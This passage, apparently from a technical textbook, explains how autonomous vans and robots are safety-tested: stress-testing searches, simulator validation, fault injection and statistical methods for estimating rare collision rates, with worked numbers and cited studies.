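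A simple model shows how such a backlog can build up. Suppose an operator has 1,000 vans and 20 remote assistants. Each assistant takes a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. On an ordinary day, each van sends one request every five hours. That makes 200 requests an hour, and almost no van has to wait. During a power cut, each moving van reaches a dark signal every 5 minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five of them. If all the vans kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the assistants can answer. The queue grows until about 500 vans are stopped and the other 500 send 1,200 requests an hour. Each van then waits about 25 minutes for an answer.

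Stopping to ask for confirmation is sensible for a single van, because the answer comes within a minute or so, but it fails when the whole fleet does it at once. By the figures for the quiet street, a van that has to stand for 25 minutes should pull over, but it can't if it is waiting in the middle of a junction with other vehicles around it. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. Someone may then need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

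According to SFCTA, the stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve Waymo's cars manually at least 63 times. The backlog also slowed the Waymo hotline that emergency crews use to report problems such as a blocked fire engine. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

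Waymo could have withdrawn its cars earlier. It told reporters at 4 pm that it was still operating, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At 5:46 pm, the mayor messaged Waymo's chief executive about a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, and the company paused the service at 6 pm. Waymo said at the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Software and management both contributed, because the cars' software produced the requests and the operator had too little capacity to answer them.

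Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the model, if the vans requested confirmation at one dark signal in 20 instead of one in five, they would send 600 requests an hour and the backlog would disappear. But they would also cross more dark junctions without a human check, so the operator would first have to show this was safe.

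Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of cars to remote assistants was, or when it would increase its capacity. Without this information, the city can't judge whether the changes would prevent another backlog. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The backup would need its own staff and data connection, since an earthquake could disable the mobile network as well as the traffic lights.

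Information about power cuts doesn't help with other events that affect many cars at once. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, the company withdrew the service in advance, starting at 4 am (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Cars at the depot don't block anyone or need remote assistance. But withdrawing a fleet leaves its passengers without transport, so the operator has to decide beforehand how bad a forecast must be to justify it.

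## Searching for failures before release

Before release, the van's engineers have to create situations such as a half-hidden child in low sun, rather than wait for them to occur on a public road. They test the model and its runtime guardrails together to find the situations in which the van fails. There are far more situations than anyone can test, so the engineers need good ways to choose among them. They also need to know whether a result in a simulator would be the same on the road.

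### Describing a scenario with numbers

A scenario is a short traffic event, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car in front of a van. Engineers describe it with parameters such as the van's speed, the distance at which the child appears, the child's walking speed, the height of the sun, the grip of the road and the length of the parked car. Choosing one value for each parameter gives one concrete test.

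With 10 values for each of the six parameters, there are one million (10⁶) tests. At 20 s each, they take about 5,600 hours of computing, which a thousand computers could finish in under six hours. Adding a seventh parameter, such as the colour of the child's coat, multiplies the number of tests by ten. With ten parameters, the same computers would need more than six years. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, call this the "parameter explosion" problem and note that it is worse in cities than on motorways.

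Even a full grid can miss failures between its test points. If the engineers vary the child's distance in steps of 7.5 m, they might test 18.75 m and 26.25 m and never notice a failure that occurs only between 20 and 25 m.

Another method needs fewer tests because it only requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. For six parameters with 10 values each, fewer than 150 tests are enough. They will usually expose a failure caused by the combination of low sun and a dark coat, but can easily miss one that also requires a wet road.

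### Tests from crashes and recorded drives

Engineers can also start from situations that have already happened. According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo takes its scenarios from human crashes and near misses, from its own test drives, and from experts who know the vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD).

Recorded drives mostly contain uneventful traffic, so engineers alter them. Topan and colleagues describe changing the vehicle's approach speed, changing when another car crosses, or adding a vehicle that blocks the view. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated driving benchmark, pairs each unfamiliar scenario with a familiar one in the same place and traffic. If the van stops for a person on foot but not for a person pushing a wheelbarrow, the engineers know that the wheelbarrow caused the failure.

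Crash records show which situations kill people. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react. It avoided about 32 of those collisions and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the outcome was much the same as in the original crash.

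The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it looks, because replacing a drunk or reckless driver with any sober one would also prevent the crash. A follow-up by the same team, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), therefore compared the software with a model of an attentive, sober human who is already looking at the danger. No real driver is always this attentive. The model started each conflict with the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison covered only the emergency response. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

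The collision counts differ by only two cases, and Waymo supplied the software, the simulations and the reference driver. Scanlon and colleagues also acknowledge that it is difficult to reconstruct a crash from police reports alone. More importantly, crashes by human drivers don't include the accidents that only software would cause, such as a car pulling over with a person underneath it.

Waymo later used the reference driver as a release criterion in San Francisco and Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues explain that the software has to do at least as well as the reference in each group of related scenarios, such as conflicts with a particular kind of road user. It doesn't have to match the reference in every test, partly because the reference gets the best result of braking, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a human would have to pick one. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they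 occur in traffic, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate.

### Letting an algorithm search

Most of the million tests in a grid are uninformative because the van passes them easily. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm concentrates on the runs that come close to failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method, which would work like this for the van:

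1. The simulator starts a scenario that contains the van, its guardrails and the other road users.
2. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance. The child might speed up, for instance, or the measured distance might be 1 m too long.
3. The simulator advances by one step, and the algorithm receives a reward of log p, where p is the probability of that disturbance. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
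4. If the run ends in a collision, the algorithm receives a large reward R_E. If not, it loses d points, where d is the distance by which the van missed the child.
5. The algorithm starts again and favours the choices that led to higher totals, while still trying some new ones.

Suppose R_E is 100. A collision that needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 100 + ln(0.01) ≈ 95.4. A collision that needs a combination of disturbances with a probability of 1 in 100,000 scores 88.5. A likely run (probability 0.125) in which the van misses the child by 3 m scores −2.1 − 3 = −5.1. The algorithm therefore searches for a collision first and then for a more probable one. The miss distance guides the search before it finds a collision, because a miss by 1 m scores higher than a miss by 3 m.

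The algorithm only has to control the simulator's random numbers, so that it can return to an earlier situation by repeating the same ones. It needs no information about how the tested system works. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for piloted aircraft. They had received the system as a finished program and had no access to its internal state. They searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18, where a near-collision meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

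One of the failures found was a real weakness in the system, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to keep the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Some other near-collisions happened only when a pilot flew aggressively against the system's advice for several seconds before obeying it. In others, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their simulator suggested, because it left out the early warnings that real pilots receive. The search can rank failures only by the probabilities engineers give it.

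It can also compare two systems by looking for sequences in which one fails and the other does not. A search from 2,700 starting situations found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, and 39 that occurred only with the predecessor. This is useful before an update, when a new version may be better on average but worse in certain situations.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found failures that were more likely to occur, using less computation, when a neural network guided the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reported that the search tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and keeps finding the same kinds of failure. Building knowledge of driving into the reward produced a wider range of failures.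 For example, the van's engineers could give no reward for a collision with someone who jumps out 5 m ahead.

An unsuccessful search doesn't show that the system is safe. In the 82 two-aircraft situations where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell without a formal proof whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

### Replay, simulation, hardware and track

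The same scenario can run on four kinds of test platform, which differ in how much of the van is real.

| Test | What is real | Claims it can support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | The sensor data | How often the detector misses people or the van brakes for nothing | Lowest |
| Closed-loop simulation | The driving software | Whether the van avoids a collision | Higher, and someone has to check the simulator's realism |
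| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the van's own computer | Whether commands arrive in time | Special equipment, and each run takes as long as the real event |
| Test track | The whole van | How brakes, tyres and sensors behave | A site, staff and dummies, with few runs a day |

Replaying recorded drives is enough to find needless braking. Topan and colleagues point out that a false trigger already counts as a failure, so there is no need to simulate what the car does next, and that replay uses orders of magnitude fewer resources. Replay is much less suitable for finding collisions. Suppose the recorded van braked at 6 m/s² for a child and the new software doesn't brake. After 2 s, the recorded van has travelled 18 m, but with the new software it would have travelled 30 m, so the software is receiving images recorded 12 m behind where the van would be.

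*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that common replay scores, such as the average distance between the planned and recorded routes, had almost no correlation with results in closed-loop simulation. The paper proposes adding synthetic views from other positions, which brought the scores much closer to the closed-loop results without a full simulation. Because the study compared both methods with simulated results, it doesn't show how well either predicts real driving.

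Hardware-in-the-loop tests feed simulated sensor signals to the computer that will be installed in the van. An ordinary simulator can pause while the software calculates, which hides delays. If the van's computer takes 0.1 s longer than the engineers assumed, the van travels another 1.5 m before it brakes. However, these tests run in real time, so one rig would take 232 days of nonstop testing to complete the million runs.

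On a track with 30 runs a day, the million tests would take about 91 years. Engineers therefore use the track mainly to check the other methods. Kusano and colleagues wanted results within weeks of receiving a new software version, so they relied mostly on simulation, much of it built from sensor data they had recorded on a track. They then checked the simulated results with track tests.

### Checking a simulator against a real drive

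The most direct way to check a simulator is to re-run a real drive in it. Engineers give the simulator the same vehicle, software version and sensor inputs as the recorded drive, then compare the results. Topan and colleagues treat any difference as a measure of the simulator's error and recommend repeating the check whenever the simulator or the software changes.

A learned driving model may behave slightly differently each time, so a single run is not enough. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes three runs of the same model on a real route, three in an ordinary simulator, and three with images that a neural network reconstructed from camera recordings. It compares failures, the shape of the route, and how often the car left its corridor. With the reconstructed images, the car followed the real route more closely and steered more steadily, but the paper calls the results preliminary.

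*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used more data, pairing 138 real drives through intersections and 75 through curves with neural reconstructions of the same events. The real and simulated values had a correlation above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Because the correlation was so high, adding 781 additional simulated events to the 138 real ones at intersections gave an estimate of the average closest distance as precise as 807 real events would have given.

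A good result on one machine doesn't carry over to another. For a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed. Training a small model to correct the simulator's output raised the correlation to 0.62. The researchers, most of whom work at NVIDIA, acknowledge that they studied averages and not rare failures. A simulator can accurately reproduce the usual distance between cars but fail to reproduce a rare drive in which the detector misses a child.

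Simulator errors can also differ from one quantity to another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulator with a real vehicle performing the same rotation. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the real roll. An engineer who relied on it would worry too much about sideways acceleration and too little about the vehicle tipping over. For safety, the researchers ran real trials only where the simulator predicted no danger. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the simulator unchecked in the dangerous conditions for which engineers need it most. Other studies avoid the danger by using small vehicles. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a scaled-down car on two tracks, and acknowledges that it may not reproduce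 the suspension or weight distribution of a full-size car.

Simulated weather has to be checked separately. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, distinguishes direct from indirect evaluation. For the van, a direct check would compare the simulated rain with real rain, for example in how far a camera can see through it. An indirect check would compare how often the detector misses people in each. The indirect check is closer to what the engineers want to know, but they have to repeat it when they change the detector, because a flaw in the simulated rain that didn't affect the old network may affect the new one.

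### Testing robots in generated video

Building a simulator for every kitchen or warehouse takes a lot of work, so some robot developers use a world model instead. This is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. The robot's control model uses the predicted images to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats, so the test runs inside a generated video.

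Several recent studies report that their test results agree closely with results from real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its results for eight control models with a public leaderboard of real trials and found a correlation of 0.989. The test took 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six models, each with 90 real sessions, but its world model received the movements from those sessions, so the robots could not react to the world model's mistakes. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88.

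These figures show that world models can help developers choose the better of two robots, but not that the predicted failure rates are right. Suppose three robots succeed in 20%, 50% and 70% of real attempts and in 40%, 70% and 90% of generated ones. The correlation is 1, but the best robot fails in 30% of real attempts, three times the predicted 10%.

World models' errors tend to overstate how well the robot performs. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a world model that showed the robot completing tasks after it had failed to grasp the object. Additional training reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though the "true" outcomes in that study came from a conventional simulator.

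The program that judges the videos can make the same kind of error. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a check of an automatic judge on 48 videos of real robots, half of them failures. The judge scored six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes. The same study found that some world models reversed the real ranking of two robots when a faster setting was used to generate the video.

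A world model can also predict the right number of failures for the wrong reason. *WorldFailBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed while putting an object down, but the world model showed it failing earlier, while carrying the object. In another example, someone had moved the basket the robot was supposed to put things in. The robot's real success rate fell sharply, but the world model continued to predict success. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether each kind of change, such as a different layout or a differently worded instruction, leads to the same pattern of failures in simulation and in reality.

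All these studies measure whether robots complete their tasks, and the robots often fail. None tests whether a world model can reproduce a failure that happens once in a thousand encounters, which the van's engineers would need.

### Injecting faults to test the guardrails

A good driving model rarely triggers its guardrails. If the van's detector misses 1 person in 1,000, a million simulated encounters test the lidar brake only about 1,000 times. Engineers can test the brake much more often by deliberately causing the detector to fail, which is called fault injection.

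| Injected fault | How the engineers create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Delete the person from the detector's output | The lidar brake stops the van |
| Frozen sensor | Keep sending the last lidar frame | A monitor notices the repetition and the van stops |
| Late command | Hold back the braking command for 0.3 s | A timer notices the delay and triggers a backup brake |

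The engineers have to calculate how quickly each guardrail must react. Suppose the lidar freezes when a person is 40 m ahead and the van is approaching at 15 m/s. The lidar brake will keep using the 40 m reading as the van gets closer. The van needs 26.25 m to stop, so the monitor has (40 − 26.25) / 15 ≈ 0.9 s to detect the freeze. If instead the brake command arrives 0.3 s late, the stopping distance grows by 4.5 m, and a van that should have started braking 26.25 m from the person hits them at about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h).

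The engineers also have to count both failures to brake in time and needless braking. Suppose they delete the person in 10,000 runs, and the lidar brake acts too late in 10 and not at all in 5. That is 1.5 failures per 1,000 runs, which exceeds the failure budget of 1 in 1,000. In another 10,000 runs with a clear road, the brake intervenes 4 times. These runs last 20 s each, or 56 hours in total, so the van would make a needless emergency stop about every 14 hours. If the engineers make the brake more sensitive, the failures might fall from 15 to 5 while the needless stops rise from 4 to 40, or one about every 1.4 hours. Counting only the failures would miss this increase.

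Automatic event counts need to be checked. Topan and colleagues set their analysis programs to flag too many events rather than too few, and people then review the flagged events.

Deleting a person from the detector's output leaves the lidar data untouched, so the lidar brake still receives clear data about someone the detector has supposedly missed. The test therefore can't reveal cases where both layers miss someone, for example in heavy rain. To find those, the engineers need to collect the detector's actual misses from recorded drives and replay the lidar data from those moments.

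Scenario tests may not include sensor failures. Kusano and colleagues state that their collision-avoidance tests exclude such failures, which Waymo examines by other methods.

### Failures that the tests leave out

A search algorithm can vary only the parameters engineers give it. If simulated pedestrians can only walk, run and stop, the search cannot produce the Cruise accident, in which another car threw a woman into the robotaxi's path. The National Academies warn that machines on public roads will encounter new kinds of objects even inside their ODD. Engineers can add these objects to the simulator only after learning about them, so the first encounter will happen on the road.

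A simulator can also hide perception errors if its images are clearer than real ones. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 on real streets, and 60% of these misses are due to glare from a low sun. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the glare, the detector will miss only 0.4 in 1,000 there, and the van will seem safer than it is. Running more simulations will make this estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to the real rate.

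Developers can also fit the van to its tests without intending to. Suppose they try 20 versions of the driving model on the same 1,000 scenarios, and every version has a true failure rate of 2% on such scenarios. On average a version fails 20 tests, but by chance the best version will typically fail only about 12. If the developers report that version's score, they will claim a failure rate of about 1.2% for a model that is no better than the others. The effect is stronger if they also retrain the model on the scenarios it failed.

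The usual protection is to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers and use them only for the release decision. As with held-out images, near-copies of known scenarios would spoil the reserved set. Once the developers use a reserved scenario to correct the model, they need a new one for the next release.

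## Estimating how often the machine will fail

Searching for failures shows how the van can fail but not how often it will. The van's failure budget allows one serious pedestrian collision in ten million hours, and the engineers need evidence that the true rate is no higher. The simplest evidence is a long period of driving without a collision.

### The rule of three

Suppose collisions occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in n hours is then

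P(no collisions) = e^(−λn).

After n hours without a collision, the engineers can rule out any rate at which such a clean record would have had a probability below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free hours is about 3/n. This is why Topan and colleagues need about 60,000 error-free hours for a target of one conflict in 20,000 hours. The van's target of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour requires 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million failure-free hours. A thousand vans driving day and night would take 3.4 years to accumulate that many hours.

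*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research organisation RAND, is the classic statement of the problem. It concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
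|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Estimating the rate of less serious events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the reported human injury rate. Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. A company with a fleet in service can therefore cover the distance in the first row, but a developer who needs the evidence before release still cannot.

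The required hours also depend on the confidence level. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. The van would need about 7 million hours at 50% confidence and 46 million at 99%.

A safe van can easily fail such a test. If its true collision rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a collision. Even at a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. After one collision, the engineers would need about 47 million hours in total, with no further collisions, to support the same claim.

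The rule also assumes that the test driving resembles customers' driving. Topan and colleagues point out that a dataset with too many motorway miles can't support a claim about urban junctions. Even a large total may include few hours in some conditions. If 1% of the 60,000 error-free hours took place in heavy rain, those 600 hours only show that the failure rate in heavy rain is below about one in 200 hours.

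CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, therefore keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions and calculates how uncertain it is:

u = W / (N + W),

where N is the number of observations and W is usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, detected or missed, 998 encounters in clear weather leave an uncertainty of 0.2%, while 8 encounters in heavy rain at night leave 20%. This doesn't reduce the amount of driving the van needs, but it shows the engineers which conditions they have hardly tested.

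### Testing each layer separately

The 30 million hours of testing seem avoidable because the van has two layers of protection and each figure in the budget looks easy to test by itself. The budget assumes that the van must brake for a person once every 10 hours, that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of these people, and that the lidar brake misses 1 in 1,000 of the people the detector missed.

By the rule of three, the engineers can show that the detector meets its target failure rate by recording about 3,000 encounters with no misses, which takes 30,000 hours. To test the lidar brake the same way, they need about 3,000 cases where the detector missed a person, and the brake must detect the person every time. The detector misses only one person in 10,000 hours, so collecting 3,000 misses takes 3,000 × 10,000 = 30 million hours.

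This is not a coincidence. If r is the number of encounters per hour and p₁ and p₂ are the permitted miss rates of the two layers, the test of the second layer takes

(3 / p₂) × 1 / (r p₁) = 3 / (r p₁ p₂)

hours. The product r p₁ p₂ is the target for the whole van, so testing the layers separately takes at least as long as testing them together.

Engineers can save time only by staging scenes that the detector misses. For example, they could place dummies in dark clothing on a wet test track until they have 3,000 scenes in which the detector fails. They then have to argue that these scenes are as hard for the lidar as the ones the detector would miss naturally.

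Suppose 20% of natural misses happen in heavy rain, and the lidar brake misses 1 person in 100 in heavy rain and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. Its overall miss rate is then about 2 in 1,000, twice the permitted rate. In 3,000 natural misses, it would fail about six times and almost certainly not pass. But if it were tested on 3,000 artificial scenes and only 2% had heavy rain, it would fail about 0.9 times on average and have a 41% chance of passing.

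The engineers can compare the causes of the artificial misses with those of natural ones, but they will collect only about three natural misses in 30,000 hours of test driving.

### Making dangerous encounters more frequent

Simulated driving is much faster than real driving, but a simulation with realistic traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more frequent and then corrects the result. If p(x) is the probability of a sequence of events x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, each collision counts with the weight

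W(x) = p(x) / q(x).

Suppose a child beside the road steps out in front of the van in 1 of 100,000 passes. The engineers raise this to 1 in 10 in simulation, so each step-out has a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 simulated passes, about 1,000 children step out and the van hits 10 of them. The estimated collision rate is 10 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁷ per pass. With realistic traffic, the engineers would need about 100 million passes to see 10 collisions.

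Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues applied this idea. They trained virtual drivers only on the dangerous moments in traffic data, then tested a real car against them on test tracks. According to the article, the method reduced the required test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although the headline gives a factor of 1,000.

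*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a small town. At each moment, the test program picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous moves up to 3,000 times more probable, capping the probability of such a move at 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere. All other vehicles drove normally. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate.

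That is one crash in about 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would also have produced many crashes. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method works for a system that almost never crashes. It also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so the estimate leaves out collisions caused by failing to detect a pedestrian.

The estimate depends on p(x), the assumed frequency of dangerous behaviour in real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator used in the Autoware study, acknowledges that an accurate crash rate requires representative traffic. If children step out in 1 of 20,000 passes instead of the assumed 1 in 100,000, the van's collision rate is five times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error. To check the assumption, the engineers would have to count step-outs in recorded drives. If the van passes ten children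 an hour, 100,000 hours of recordings should contain about 10 step-outs, and 50 would show that the assumed frequency is too low.

Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed at almost the same rate as drivers in Michigan's crash records, 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. But the team had used those records to set how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, so the agreement is not an independent check.

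A second problem is that one collision with a large weight can dominate the estimate. Suppose 9 of the van's 10 collisions have a weight of 10⁻⁴, but the tenth involves behaviour that the engineers made only ten times more frequent, which gives it a weight of 0.1. That collision accounts for 99% of the estimate. If it did not occur in a repeat of the simulation, the estimated rate would be about 100 times lower. Engineers can detect this problem by repeating the simulation and by checking how much the largest weights contribute.

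In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that this instability can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier methods handled only short scenes with few road users. Altering one vehicle at a time, as in the Autoware study, keeps most of the factors in the weight at 1.

### Correcting simulation with real drives

Importance sampling takes the simulator's results as they are. Sim2Val, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses real drives to correct them. The engineers reproduce n real drives in the simulator and run k additional simulated ones. If F is the result of a real drive and G the result of its simulated copy, the estimate is

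average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × (average of G over the k additional drives).

The number β sets how much the simulator affects the estimate. Suppose the van's closest distance to other vehicles averages 10 m in the real drives, 12 m in their simulated copies and 11.5 m in the additional simulated drives. With β = 1, the estimate is 10 − 12 + 11.5 = 9.5 m. The simulator's 2 m error cancels out, so a simulator can be useful even if it is consistently wrong.

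What matters is the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the n real drives alone, is multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n).

With unlimited simulations, the fraction of variance remaining approaches 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 then leaves 19% of the variance, so the engineers need about a fifth as many real drives for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% and saves only a quarter of the drives. The number of simulations also limits the saving. In the study's junction test, which used 138 real drives and 781 additional simulated ones, the method removed 82.9% of the variance, and the most it could have removed with a perfect correlation was 85%.

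These figures apply to averages such as the closest distance, but the van's target concerns a rare event. If the van has no collisions in 100,000 real hours, F is zero in every drive and the engineers can't calculate a correlation. They would also need a very accurate simulator. When collisions are rare and equally common in simulation and reality, the correlation is roughly the share of real collisions that the simulator reproduces in the same drives, so a correlation of 0.9 would require it to reproduce about nine out of ten.

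A poor correlation is easy to notice once there are enough pairs. For the four-legged robot mentioned earlier, the simulator reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Even after the researchers corrected its output with a trained model, the total reduction was only about 6%, partly because they had to set aside 50 of their 200 pairs for training.

A difference in the mix of drives is harder to notice. The calculation assumes that the real and simulated drives are random samples of the driving the engineers want to judge, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect dangerous or interesting scenes on purpose. If the additional simulated drives include too few wet roads, the correlation may still be high even though the estimate is wrong. Engineers can look for this by comparing the conditions in the two sets and checking the estimate against new real drives.

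### Counting evidence from before the test

The rule of three uses only the van's driving record and leaves out what the engineers already know from simulations, track tests and proofs. Bayesian inference lets them express this knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it as the van drives. But they could choose a prior that makes the van look safe, and they would find it hard to justify a precise probability for every rate.

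With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors have to specify much less than a full prior. They might only claim to be 90% confident that the van's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ an hour, a tenth of the 10⁻⁷ target. They then use the least favourable of all the priors that fit this claim. That prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁸ and the remaining 10% just above the target, where a dangerous van would be hardest to tell from a safe one.

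If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and T the target, the confidence that the van meets its target after n hours without a collision is at least

θ e^(−εn) / [θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−Tn)].

The table shows how much driving the van needs to reach 95% confidence with ε = 10⁻⁸ and T = 10⁻⁷.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ | Collision-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 million |
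| 80% | 17.3 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The saving comes entirely from the prior. Engineers who begin at 95% don't need to drive at all, while those who begin at 50% need slightly more driving than under the rule of three. Their prior confidence also has to be in a failure rate below the target. If they claim 90% confidence only that the van meets the target, the least favourable prior places all safe vans exactly at the target and all dangerous ones just above it. Driving can't distinguish the two groups, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however far the van drives.

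An assessor should therefore ask where the 90% comes from. If it comes from a simulation that uses the same traffic model as the importance sampling, an error in that model would affect both. The engineers must also not count the same test drives twice, once in the prior and again in n.

A collision in the first million hours would show that the prior was too optimistic, because the chance of one would be about 1% if the van's rate really were 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without a collision, an unjustified prior can go unnoticed for a long time. Even a van that collides at ten times its target rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a collision.

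### Near misses in place of crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. In the lane-change simulation in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), estimating the rate of conflicts took about 45,000 miles of ordinary driving, while estimating the rate of crashes took 47 million. Near misses also show how a crash was avoided, and Liu and Feng argue that a driving model has to learn from these situations as well as from crashes.

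*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive to measure how close the drive came to a crash. Time to collision is how long it would take two road users to collide if they kept their current speed and direction. For a van driving at 15 m/s towards a person standing 20 m ahead, it is 1.3 s.

Engineers can extrapolate from such measurements to estimate how often crashes will happen. Suppose that in a million hours the van has 1,000 encounters with a time to collision below 1 s, 100 below 0.75 s and 10 below 0.5 s. The number falls tenfold each time the threshold drops by a quarter of a second. If the trend continues to zero, there will be 0.1 collisions in a million hours, which equals the target of 10⁻⁷ an hour.

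Extrapolating from near misses assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of them, with the same causes. But most of the van's near misses may come from late braking, while its collisions may come from people whom neither layer detects. If the van fails to react at all to one person in its path every million hours, its collision rate is 11 times the extrapolated one, but the near-miss counts are almost the same. The engineers should therefore check whether each collision resembles earlier near misses, because one that doesn't has a cause that the extrapolation left out.

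Engineers can also reduce near misses with pedestrians without making the van safer, for example by making it brake so readily that rear-end collisions increase.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

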